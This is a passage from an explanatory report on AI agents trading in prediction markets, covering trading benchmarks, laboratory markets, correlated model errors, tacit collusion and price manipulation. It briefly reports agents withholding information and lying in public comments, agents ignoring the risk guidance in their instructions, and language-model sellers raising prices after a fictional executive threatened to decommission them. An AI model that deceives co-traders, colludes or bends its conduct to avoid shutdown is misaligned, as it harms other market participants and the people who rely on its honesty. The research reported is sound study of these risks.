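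Published results disagree on whether AI forecasts add information to market prices. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, analyzed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added close to no information to a liquid market's price, and that this did not improve as the models became more powerful. Superforecasters added far more, though the data on them came from only one round. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system was less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions from a popular prediction market, but that combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone. Both results could be correct, since Vaticinus Research studied general models and *AIA Forecaster* describes a system built for forecasting.

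Prophet Arena, a live test run mainly from the University of Chicago, gives every model the same news and the latest market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events that resolved by October 11, 2025. Those events contained 72,136 contracts, about 53 each, so the number of independent results is much closer to 1,367. According to the summary in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the leading models were about as accurate as the market but didn't break even when the researchers converted the models' forecasts into bets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* also reports that the models absorbed new information more slowly than the market as events neared resolution.

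### How a good forecaster loses money

A Brier score rewards forecasts for being close to the truth, but a trader's profit depends on which side of the market price the forecast falls. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance and a Yes contract costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45 percent and another says 80. The first is closer and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.28. But the first forecaster buys No and loses almost 12 cents a contract on average after the fee, while the second buys Yes and makes about 8 cents.

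Fees and spreads can then cancel the gain from a better forecast. Suppose the best bid for Yes is 28 cents, the best ask is 32, and an agent correctly puts the chance at 35 percent. If it buys at 32 cents and waits for the result, it makes about 1.5 cents a contract on average after Kalshi's taker fee. If instead other traders come to agree, the quotes rise to 33 and 37 cents, and the agent sells at 33, it gains a cent on the price but pays about 3 cents in fees for the two trades, a net loss of about 2 cents a contract.

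An agent can also be right that a contract is underpriced and still lose most of its money by staking too much. If the true chance is 35 percent and Yes costs 30 cents, the Kelly rule described earlier stakes about 7 percent of the account. An agent that believes the chance is 50 percent stakes almost 29 percent. Each bet still has a positive expected profit, but with stakes this large, the losses outweigh the gains as the bets compound. After 50 such bets, ignoring fees, the typical account would have shrunk to about a seventh of its starting size. With the smaller stake, it would have grown by about a third.

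Agents that post offers also risk losing money because better-informed traders choose when to accept them. For example, an agent with perfectly calibrated forecasts might offer 30 cents for Yes whenever it puts the chance at 34 percent. In a quarter of these cases, there is bad news the agent hasn't seen, and the real chance is 10 percent. In the other three quarters, it is 42 percent. Informed traders always sell to the agent after bad news, but otherwise it finds a seller only a third of the time. Half its purchases therefore have a 10 percent chance of paying out and half have a 42 percent chance, an average of 26 percent. The agent loses an average of 4 cents a contract despite its calibrated forecasts.

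Training a model to be accurate can make these problems worse. Wang and colleagues cite *The losing winner*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jang, Kim and Zhang, which found that training a language-model agent to predict more accurately reduced its trading returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8 percent. An agent can be right often and still lose money by paying too much, as many ordinary traders on Polymarket do.

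### Trading tests

Four tests published in 2026 measured how AI agents' forecasts performed as trades. Zhang and colleagues' *Prediction Arena*, discussed earlier, used real money. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) and *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) simulated trades using recorded order books. Wang and colleagues calculated what five trading rules would have earned from forecasts their own agent had already made on Polymarket. The agents could see market prices in all four tests.

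| Test | AI tested | Money | Period | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | 6 leading models | $10,000 each, real | Jan 12–Mar 9, 2026 | −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polymarket | The same 6 models | Real | From Feb 9, 2026 | −1.1% on average |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 mostly low-cost models | Up to $10 a trade, simulated | Feb 6–12, 2026 | 17.6% and 6.2%; five models lost |
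| Arora and Malpani | GPT-4.1 nano | $1,000 for each of 4 events, simulated | January 2026 | −2.77% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 agent, 5 trading rules | $420–$820 staked in total, replayed | Includes March 2026 | −55.5% to 15.9% |

*Prediction Arena* is the most realistic of these tests. Its six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Grok) lost an average of 22.6 percent on Kalshi. Those that did more research did no better. Wang and colleagues point out that the agents often ignored the advice on risk in their instructions, while the limits built into the surrounding software held. The six losses are not independent, because all the agents chose from the same 29 series of markets over the same eight weeks.

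The agents traded on Polymarket for about half as long and could pick any market, so their smaller loss there doesn't show that it is an easier place to trade. One of the Grok models won 71.4 percent of its settled positions on Polymarket, the best rate in the test, but profit also depends on the prices paid. A trader who pays 80 cents a contract and wins 71 percent of the time loses about 9 cents on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a later group of models trading with pretend money, gained 6 percent on Polymarket in three days, far too short a period to separate skill from luck.

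*PolyBench* has many more forecasts, 36,165, but they cover one week of markets. Its two profitable models were Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The trading rule was crude because it did not account for the contract's price. A model could buy only if its stated confidence was above 60 percent, and it staked more when it was more confident. Someone who is 65 percent confident should buy at 40 cents and refuse at 80, but this rule stakes the same amount at either price. The profit formula also leaves out fees.

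Cheng and colleagues' chart of returns shows large jumps when a model was confident about an unlikely event and was right. In an example from Prophet Arena, reported in UChicago Computer Science's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's soccer team a 30 percent chance of winning when the market price was 11 cents, and earned nine times its stake when Toronto won. One such win covers the losses on eight other bets of the same size. But if the market's price was right, a model with no skill would also win such a bet about once in nine attempts.

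In *PredictionMarketBench*, the language model lost 2.77 percent, while an agent that traded at random lost 0.13 percent. The model lost more because it bought 2,077 contracts and the random agent bought 83. Per contract, the model lost 5.3 cents and the random agent 6.2. A simple rule that bought after unusual falls in price and sold after unusual rises made 1.67 percent, almost all of it in a single bitcoin market. The test covered four events and used a small, old model, so it mostly shows how much it costs to trade often without an advantage.

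Wang and colleagues' comparison of trading rules is the most informative about why agents lose. Their agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 percent. Staking $10 on every contract that looked cheap lost 10.7 percent, while staking more where the forecast differed more from the price lost 55.5 percent. The agent was therefore most wrong where it disagreed most with the market, as one would expect if w is small. In one case it gave an 82 percent chance that oil would stay below $100 through March, when the market price implied 35 percent. The full Kelly rule would have put 72.5 percent of the account on that forecast.

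The profitable rule returned 15.9 percent. It dropped trades where the data were old, the market was thin or the agent's confidence was low, and staked a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly formula on the rest. The same 42 trades lost 4.7 percent with a flat $10 on each, so the choice of stakes accounts for the whole profit. The confidence interval for the 15.9 percent return runs from 3.8 to 30 percent, but it treats the trades as independent. In a larger set of 132 trades with equal stakes, the return was 5.9 percent and the interval included losses. These results are reasonable evidence that a careful trading rule reduces the damage from bad forecasts, but weak evidence that any rule can turn them into a lasting profit.

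None of these tests included Cassi's system or the other specialized forecasters that now match superforecasters. Developers have also since replaced most of the models tested, so the losses of early 2026 are a poor guide to what the best agents could earn at the end of the year. A convincing test would have a specialized system trade real money for a year, across hundreds of unrelated events, with its trading rule fixed in advance.

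Measuring how an AI agent's trades affect a market requires a live test, because a replay leaves out the other traders' reactions. *PolyBench* makes an agent pay more as it uses up the cheapest recorded offers, which is better than assuming that it can buy any amount at one price. But in a real market, people and programs might see the purchase, guess the reason for it and change their quotes. The difference between a replay and a real market is small for a $10 trade. It could be very large if thousands of accounts used the same model and tried to buy the same contract at once, since a replay would let them all buy at the old price.

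## Laboratory markets made up of AI agents

Unlike replays, laboratory markets include traders' reactions to one another. Researchers give AI agents the information they trade on, so the researchers know what the price should be. In these experiments, agents combined simple pieces of private information fairly well and complicated ones badly. Copies of one model made largely the same mistakes. Some agents also traded less aggressively than competitors should, usually without any agreement or threat.

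### Three traders and three facts

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) asked teams of three agents whether a company's profits would exceed a million next quarter. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed a million, and each fact had an even chance of being true. No agent knew all three facts, but together they always knew enough to settle the question. The agents took turns trading against Hanson's scoring rule, so none had to wait for a trading partner. Each started with a simulated £1,000 and had one, two or three turns.

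In the easiest version, all three facts are true, and the answer is Yes if at least two are. The first agent knows that its own fact is true, which makes Yes 75 percent likely, so it should trade until the price reaches 75 percent. The second agent can infer from that price that the first fact is true, because a false one would have led to a price of 25 percent. The second agent knows that its own fact is also true, so the answer must be Yes.

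The very hard version is a form of a well-known logic puzzle. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each wear a red or white hat and can see the other two hats but not their own. A contract pays $1 if exactly two hats are red. All three are red, so the contract is worthless, but each person sees two red hats and can't tell whether two or three hats are red.

Anna trades first and sets the price at 50 cents. If she had seen two white hats, she would have known that the contract couldn't pay and set the price at zero, so Ben's and Carl's hats can't both be white. Ben trades next and leaves the price at 50 cents. If Carl's hat were white, Ben would know that his own was red, could count the red hats, and would move the price to zero or a dollar. Carl therefore has to infer from the unchanged price that his own hat is red. He can see two more red hats, so he should sell until the price reaches zero.

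Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models in 12 teams, and another 576 in April, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets that finished within 10 percentage points of the truth.

| Version | Yes if | True facts | Median probability of right answer, January | Near the truth, four strongest January teams | Near the truth, April teams |
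|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are true | All three | Almost 100% | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are true | Two | Almost 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are true | All three | 73% | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | All three | 50% | 22% | 17% |

The medium version is easier than the hard one because the third agent knows that its own fact is false, which is enough to rule out Yes. In the very hard version, the median market ended at 50 percent, the price the first agent should have set before any agent had learned from the others. A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that rational traders would eventually reach the right price in all four versions, so the traders, rather than the contract, caused the failures.

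The stronger April models mostly avoided confident mistakes. Only 10 percent of their very hard markets ended near the wrong answer, compared with 30 percent for all the January teams. But two thirds of these markets ended close to 50 percent. A price like that won't badly mislead anyone, but it gives no indication of the answer, even though the three agents' combined information was enough to determine it. Stronger models released since April may do better.

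People find this kind of reasoning hard too. Galanis cites an estimate that only 22 percent of people can reason about other people's reasoning to a fourth level. In 664 laboratory markets with human traders, Page and Siemroth found that prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information. The comparison with the agents is loose because Galanis didn't put people in the same markets.

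Half of the January markets let agents post public comments, but the comments didn't make prices more accurate. This result is fairly solid because the experiment could have detected quite a small effect. If all three agents had told the truth, even the very hard version would have been trivial. Agents' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, which may suggest that they held information back, though length is a crude measure of secrecy. A language model that judged the comments also found more withholding and lying in the harder versions.

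The agents don't seem to have planned this secrecy well. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and the agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when they knew the market would last nine. The first two agents also didn't reveal more on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them.

Galanis ran 1,728 more markets in which agents first read a summary of what had affected accuracy and profits in the earlier ones. This feedback didn't improve prices either, and the agents' comments became more guarded. Extra rounds and instructions to think ahead also made no detectable difference. The starting price had no effect on average, though it did matter in the very hard version.

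On order books like Kalshi's, agents also have to find someone to trade with. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models instead of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private limit on what they should pay or accept. Competition should have produced six trades per round at about $2.

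By the fifth round, trades among Smith's human subjects typically differed from $2 by 3.5 percent. The difference was 12 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, 16 percent for GPT-5.4 and 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 agents completed only two to four trades per round, partly because they kept improving their own offers by a cent instead of accepting another trader's. Smith's figures come from a single session, so the exact gap is uncertain. The goods were worth different amounts to different traders, whereas an event contract pays everyone the same. The experiment therefore tests how well agents use an order book, not how well they forecast.

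*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a market experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs made random offers and were barred only from trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as people did. Random mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but mistakes that come from the same model often don't.

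### Mistakes that don't cancel out

Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error variance of their average forecast is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r) / N. The average of n independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

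For 1,000 agents with an error correlation r of 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / 500.5, or about two. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so a million such agents would also count as about two. Markets weight traders by money, but the formula is still a useful guide to how much a crowd of agents adds.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations in a market that used Hanson's rule. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded on batches of 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The copies started with $100 each, traded in random order for three rounds per question, and staked more when their confidence was further above the price. They kept their winnings from one question to the next, so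 accurate copies gained influence.

The ten copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so they counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favored the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, while one copy working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time. The market's margin of error was about 5 points, so it wasn't clearly worse, but using ten traders didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies.

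Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers raters preferred. After this step, the correlation between copies of Tulu 3, an open model, rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. But the larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 percent, so a more uniform crowd can still be more accurate. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the problem, because models can learn the same misconceptions from the same texts.

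*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined the probabilities that three companies' models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave for 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people.

That figure probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome shifts every forecaster's error by the same amount. Suppose every event has exactly a 50 percent chance, and two forecasters' estimates miss this by independent amounts, typically 10 percentage points. Their errors by Spiro's measure would still have a correlation of 0.96.

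The direction of the models' errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated the chance of Yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, so agents built on them would tend to buy Yes too often. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models giving trading signals also leaned in one direction, even though the researchers queried each model separately. Newer models may not be more independent, since Begin and colleagues cite a survey of more than 350 language models in which the more capable models' errors were more correlated.

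Using several models helps, but the benefit is limited. In Begin and colleagues' tests of four small models, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. If those figures held for a very large crowd, splitting it evenly between two models would raise the effective number of independent forecasters from 1.5 to 1.9. Four models would raise it to 2.1, and adding more could not raise it above 2.5. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering accuracy. Making their answers much more random reduced the correlation further but also lowered accuracy.

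Giving agents different information could help more, because it could make their errors more independent even if they all used the same model. If the correlation between errors were 0.1, a large crowd would count as ten independent forecasters rather than two. An agent with a retailer's sales records and another with a union's survey of its members would often be wrong about unemployment for different reasons. Neither Spiro nor Begin and colleagues tested this, since their models had only the question, any background supplied with it, and what they had learned in training.

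Existing market prices contain some information that the models lack. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with market prices and found that the sizes of the models' errors and the market's errors had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41. In *AIA Forecaster*, the best combination for heavily traded markets gave the AI forecast about a third of the weight and the market price the rest. If agents with the same errors dominated trading, the price would be closer to the AI forecast, and combining the two would help less.

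People who consult models before trading could also spread the models' errors. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from both getting closer to the truth. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated.

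### Holding back without an agreement

Prices can also be wrong because well-informed traders hold back. Each of their purchases moves the price toward the truth and reduces the profit on the next one, so informed traders would earn more if they all bought less. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors all hold back in this way without communicating.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. When two informed traders compete, they move the price two thirds of the way to the asset's true value on average. As a cartel, they would move it only halfway and each earn an eighth more than by competing. If the same proportions applied to a contract priced at 30 cents with a true chance of 60 percent, the price would rise to 50 cents under competition and 45 cents under a cartel.

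In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put learning programs into a version of Kyle's model. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. They were not language models. They ended up earning more than they would have if they had competed, and prices became less informative.

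In some markets, the programs learned to punish one another. They traded cautiously while the price stayed near the level that collusion would produce. If it moved far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which discouraged cheating by costing them all money. This works only when outsiders do little random trading, because otherwise the programs can't tell whether cheating or random trades moved the price. It also requires many investors who pay little attention to information about the asset's value, because their trades keep prices from adjusting fully.

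In other markets, the same result came from a flaw in learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive strategies have more variable profits, and a program may permanently abandon a good one after an unlucky loss. After a lucky gain, the program keeps using the strategy, and its estimate of the strategy's value returns to normal. Cautious strategies therefore survive even without punishment. More random trading strengthens this kind of restraint but makes restraint based on punishment harder to sustain.

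Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. His objection to the word is fair, and the lack of an agreement may matter legally, but the price is less informative either way.

Tran and Yu tested directly whether traders punish a rival for cheating. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. The Q-learning traders had moved 86 percent of the way from competition to the cartel outcome, but the rival didn't react to the cheating at all. The cheater earned an extra 23 percent of a normal period's profit. When there was very little random trading, rivals responded weakly, but not enough to make cheating unprofitable.

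Language models in the same trading game also rarely punished rivals unless Tran and Yu told them to. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned through training to order a quantity equal to the asset's value stated in its prompt. In one market it earned as much as a cartel would by doing this, but it traded the same way when it had no rival.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave agents more obvious opportunities to cooperate. Over 30 rounds, five sellers who valued each lot of metal at $80 traded with five buyers who valued it at $100. When GPT-4.1 sellers could message one another, the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 when they couldn't, but the margins of error overlap. A message from a fictional chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins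 raised the price to $96.26. Adding an overseer that watched for collusion barely changed the price.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price by convention, since any price between $80 and $100 would let all five buyers and five sellers trade. Struski and colleagues add that agents can ask high prices and concede only one cent at a time because they are bad at reaching a competitive price. The chief executive's message is clearer evidence, because it raised prices while the rest of the market stayed the same.

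Collusion seems easier for language models that set shop prices. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 did punish price cuts in such a game, although only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that refining agents' prompts for profit made their collusion more stable, and that the collusion persisted in new markets. An owner could therefore encourage collusion without meaning to. But more competitors make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), it raised prices by 22 percent with two language-model agents and 36 percent with three, but only 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Mixing Q-learning programs with language models prevented lasting coordination.

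### What changes when anyone can trade

Event contracts have no fixed group of sellers. Anyone who buys No at 60 cents is in effect selling Yes at 40, so sellers who ask 45 cents for Yes can lose business to any newcomer. The high prices in Agrawal and colleagues' market are therefore weak evidence about an event contract with many traders.

Newcomers also threaten informed traders who hold back. If the price stops at 45 cents and the true chance is 60 percent, an outsider who knows this can expect to make about 13 cents a contract after Kalshi's taker fee. Tran and Yu's results suggest that the existing traders usually wouldn't retaliate. With ten informed traders competing under the same pricing rule, the price in our example would reach about 57 cents. Better agents also have a reason to enter, since in Galanis's markets an agent's profit rose with its own score on an index of model ability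 and fell as its team's average score rose.

But a newcomer can make the price more accurate only by knowing something it doesn't already reflect. If only three agents can see a company's sales data, they can avoid trading on it until the result comes out. A thousand newcomers who use the same model and read the same news may repeat the existing mistake. A single trader with decisive information can help more. In Galanis's medium version, the third agent knew a fact that settled the answer, and every April market ended near the truth.

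Collusion is most plausible among market makers in thinly traded contracts. Two programs that quote 28 and 32 cents earn twice as much on each pair of trades as they would by quoting 29 and 31. A competitor can offer a better price, but there may be too little trading to make that worthwhile. Most Polymarket contracts seem safer, since Dubach's data suggest that many makers compete in the typical market. Colluding programs also need to meet repeatedly to punish one another for undercutting. They have few chances to do so in a one-off election contract, whereas bots that trade 15-minute bitcoin contracts may meet again every quarter of an hour.

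The learning flaw that Dou and colleagues found could appear in event contracts even if the same rivals don't meet repeatedly. These contracts pay all or nothing, so even a good strategy will have long losing runs. An agent that sees its recent results, as *Prediction Arena*'s agents did, may abandon a good strategy after such a run. No experiment described here tests whether losing runs make language models too cautious in event contracts.

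### Adding people and real research

The strongest evidence on correlated errors within a market comes from Begin and colleagues' experiment, which used small models of at most 70 billion parameters. Tran and Yu's trained language models had at most 4 billion. The survey of 350 models suggests that leading models might make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. Begin and colleagues' experiment can't show which effect would matter more for a market price.

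Artificial signals also remove most of the work of forecasting. Galanis's agents received facts guaranteed to be correct and the exact rule connecting them to the answer. An agent trading the unemployment contract has to find evidence, judge its reliability, and guess what other traders have already read. It may do worse than Galanis's agents because the evidence is unclear, or better because it can research the whole question instead of inferring one missing fact from a price.

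Researchers also choose which agents take part. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten GPT-5.2 agents traded after each saw the number of successes in 200 random draws. In trial runs, agents told to avoid risk rarely traded, so the researchers removed them from the experiment. In a real market, agents like these could stay out, and the price would not reflect what they knew.

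None of these markets mixed AI agents with people. Human traders might correct the agents' shared mistakes because they know things the agents don't. They might also copy the agents' trades, or lose so much money to the agents that their own views stop affecting the price. An experiment could test which of these happens by varying the share of money people control while keeping the questions and available evidence the same.

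## Experiments and market data on manipulation

Most traders in those laboratory markets were trying to profit from the contract itself. A manipulator wants to make the price wrong or fix the result in advance. In the unemployment market, someone who wanted a recession to look likely could buy Yes contracts until the price rose, without affecting unemployment. An employer that held Yes contracts could lay off workers to influence the event itself, though no single employer could change the national rate by much. An official who altered the published figure would be manipulating the source that decides the resolution, as would someone who bought enough UMA tokens to swing a disputed Polymarket vote.

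When a manipulator pushes a price away from the accurate forecast, other traders can profit by trading against it, which corrects the price. Trading can't correct manipulation of the event itself or of the source used to settle the contract, because the contract pays on the changed result and an accurate forecaster would bet on that result. Better AI forecasters could therefore help a great deal against false prices but do little to stop people from manipulating events or sources.

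### The case for welcoming manipulators

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that someone trying to distort a price can make it more accurate. They start from Kyle's trading model and add a trader who wants the price to be near some target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average target has no effect on the price. The remaining uncertainty makes the manipulator's trades look random. Informed traders profit from random trades, so a bigger, less predictable manipulator gives more people a reason to do research.

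Kyle's model shows how this could work. If N traders know an asset's true value, they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way to it on average, and each expects to earn K / ((N + 1)√N), where K rises in proportion to the amount of uninformed trading. Suppose K is $1,000 and finding out the true value costs $190. Two traders would earn $236 each, but a third would cut everyone's earnings to $144, so only two do the research and the price moves two thirds of the way to the true value. If a manipulator doubles the uninformed trading, K becomes $2,000, four traders can earn $200 each, and the price moves four fifths of the way.

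The improvement comes entirely from the newcomers. If nobody else can do the research in time, the same two traders still move the price only two thirds of the way. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* also argues that a particular purchase can push the price the wrong way, but that prices are more accurate on average when other traders know manipulators may be present, because they expect to win money from them. Hanson accepts that this "isn't an absolute guarantee".

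AI agents could strengthen this effect by making research cheaper. If research cost $60 in our example, five traders would find it worthwhile even without a manipulator. But the model assumes that every informed trader knows the truth, which wouldn't hold for agents that make the same errors.

Early laboratory experiments with people mostly supported Hanson. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some traders a bonus when outside observers made the forecast those traders wanted. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. However, the manipulators lost money on bad trades, which gave them a reason to hold back.

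*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tested manipulators who had no reason to care about their trading losses. Eight traders each received a clue that was right two thirds of the time. In 16 of the 20 rounds with manipulation, they were joined by a well-funded manipulator who knew the answer and was paid only for how wrongly the observers invested. The manipulators destroyed the market's ability to inform observers. The experiment had only one session of each type, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it shows that the earlier results depended on manipulators caring about their losses. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades. Offers that had not yet been accepted remained informative, so an AI agent that looked only at the last trade would have missed that information.

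### What a false price costs

Hanson's scoring rule makes the cost easy to calculate. Suppose b is 100, the true probability is 50 percent, and a manipulator wants to raise the price from 50 cents to 70. That takes about 85 Yes contracts and costs $51.08. The contracts are worth $42.36 on average, so the expected loss is $8.72. For a true probability p and a false price r, starting from an accurate price, the expected loss is

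b × [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

With b at 1,000, the manipulator would need $511 to buy the contracts and would expect to lose $87 by holding them until they settle. If nobody else trades, the manipulator can instead sell them back at the formula's prices and recover the full $511.

A trader who knows that the true chance is 50 percent can buy No until the price returns to 50 cents. The trader pays $33.65 for contracts with an expected value of $42.36, for an expected profit of $8.72. The manipulator must then spend another $51.08 to restore the false price. To reverse ten such corrections, the manipulator would spend about $511 in total and expect to lose about $87 of it.

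On an order book with 100 Yes contracts for sale at every cent from 51 to 69, buying them all costs $1,140. The expected loss is $190, plus about $32 in Kalshi's taker fees. With ten times as many offers, the expected loss would be ten times as large. Pushing the price twice as far would make it roughly four times as large. The scoring rule with b at 100 is comparable to a very thin order book, with about four contracts at each cent.

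Holding a false price is also harder on an order book. The formula's price stays at 70 cents until somebody trades, but on an order book anyone can immediately post a new offer at 51. The manipulator has to keep buying whatever other traders will sell. If they sell 10,000 contracts at 69 cents, the manipulator's expected loss on those alone is $1,900.

AI agents could be among those sellers, but an agent that has learned to rely on market prices may trade less or not at all. Suppose it gives its own forecast a weight of 0.2 and the price a weight of 0.8, as in the earlier example. If its own forecast is 50 percent and the price is 70 cents, its combined estimate is 66 percent. It then expects a profit of 4 cents before fees, instead of the 20 cents it would expect from its own forecast alone, and its stake under the Kelly rule is a fifth as large. If the manipulator raises the price only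 to 55 cents, the agent expects a 1-cent profit, which is less than Kalshi's fee, so it doesn't trade. Relying on the price usually makes the agent more accurate, but it also keeps the agent from correcting small distortions.

### Random bets in 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether small price distortions last by betting on Manifold, a site where users write most of the questions and a formula sets the prices. They randomly assigned each of 817 markets to receive a Yes bet large enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points, a No bet large enough to lower it by 5 points, or no bet.

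The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The last figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Because the assignment was random, this is much better evidence than most historical cases provide, since in those cases researchers have to guess what the price would have been without the manipulation.

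Some markets resisted better than others:

| Market | Share of the gap closed after a week | Same share for other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The other differences were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

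Manifold's currency, Mana, cost a dollar per 100 during the main experiment. Users could give their winnings to charity but could not withdraw them. Rasooly and Rozzi also skipped any market where their bet would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. In a market at 50 percent, a trader who reversed a 200-Mana bet could expect to gain only about 10 Mana, or 10 cents for charity, so it isn't surprising that many traders left the price alone.

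A follow-up in 110 markets used a currency that traders could redeem for dollars, less a 5 percent fee. Rasooly and Rozzi moved these prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the Yes group stayed above those in the No group on every day they recorded. In markets with recent trading, 43 percent of the gap closed, close to the 51 percent in the table. Real money made no clear difference, but reversing the average bet would have earned only about 60 cents in a market near 50 percent. Neither experiment shows what would happen on a Kalshi contract where the same correction would be worth thousands of dollars.

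The distortions persisted even though programs already did much of Manifold's trading and many of them looked for pricing errors, so automation alone was evidently not enough to correct them. Newer AI agents could research far more questions than those programs, but an agent would also ignore a ten-cent profit if its web searches cost more than that.

In a simulation of Rasooly and Rozzi's model with 11 cautious traders who disagreed widely, only about 40 percent of a 5-point push to the price disappeared. More of it disappeared when there were more traders, but none did when traders adopted the market price as their own belief. This suggests that an AI agent with independent evidence would work like the second opinion from Metaculus, while one that mostly repeats the price would leave the distortion in place.

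### One trader with much of the money

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one manipulator, a "whale" with far more money than the others. The bettors followed fixed equations and were not language models. They updated their beliefs as they received noisy signals about the election, while the whale always valued the contract at 60 cents, about 10 cents too high. The price error became meaningful when the whale had about 40 percent of all the money, or 67 times as much as the average bettor.

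The 40 percent figure sounds like a threshold, but the mathematics in the same paper doesn't contain one. Once the price has settled, and if the other bettors are right on average,

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

This is Wolfers and Zitzewitz's wealth-weighted average in another form. A trader who has 40 percent of the money and overvalues or undervalues the contract by 10 cents moves the price by 4 cents. If the true chance is 50 percent, a trader willing to trade as if the contract were worth a dollar would need only 8 percent of the money to move the price by 4 cents.

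The informed bettors made more money when the whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But the simulation had a fixed number of bettors, so the higher profits couldn't attract new informed bettors, which is what makes prices more accurate in their theory.

Exchanges differ in how much they let one trader bet. PredictIt, an older US market, limited each trader to $3,500 per contract in 2025. Smart and colleagues report that Kalshi advertised trades of up to $7 million per contract for individuals in 2024, and up to $100 million for institutions, while Polymarket had no binding limit. In 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised the price. Trump won, so the trader may just have been confident and correct. The order book doesn't show whether a large buyer wants to mislead people or expects to be right.

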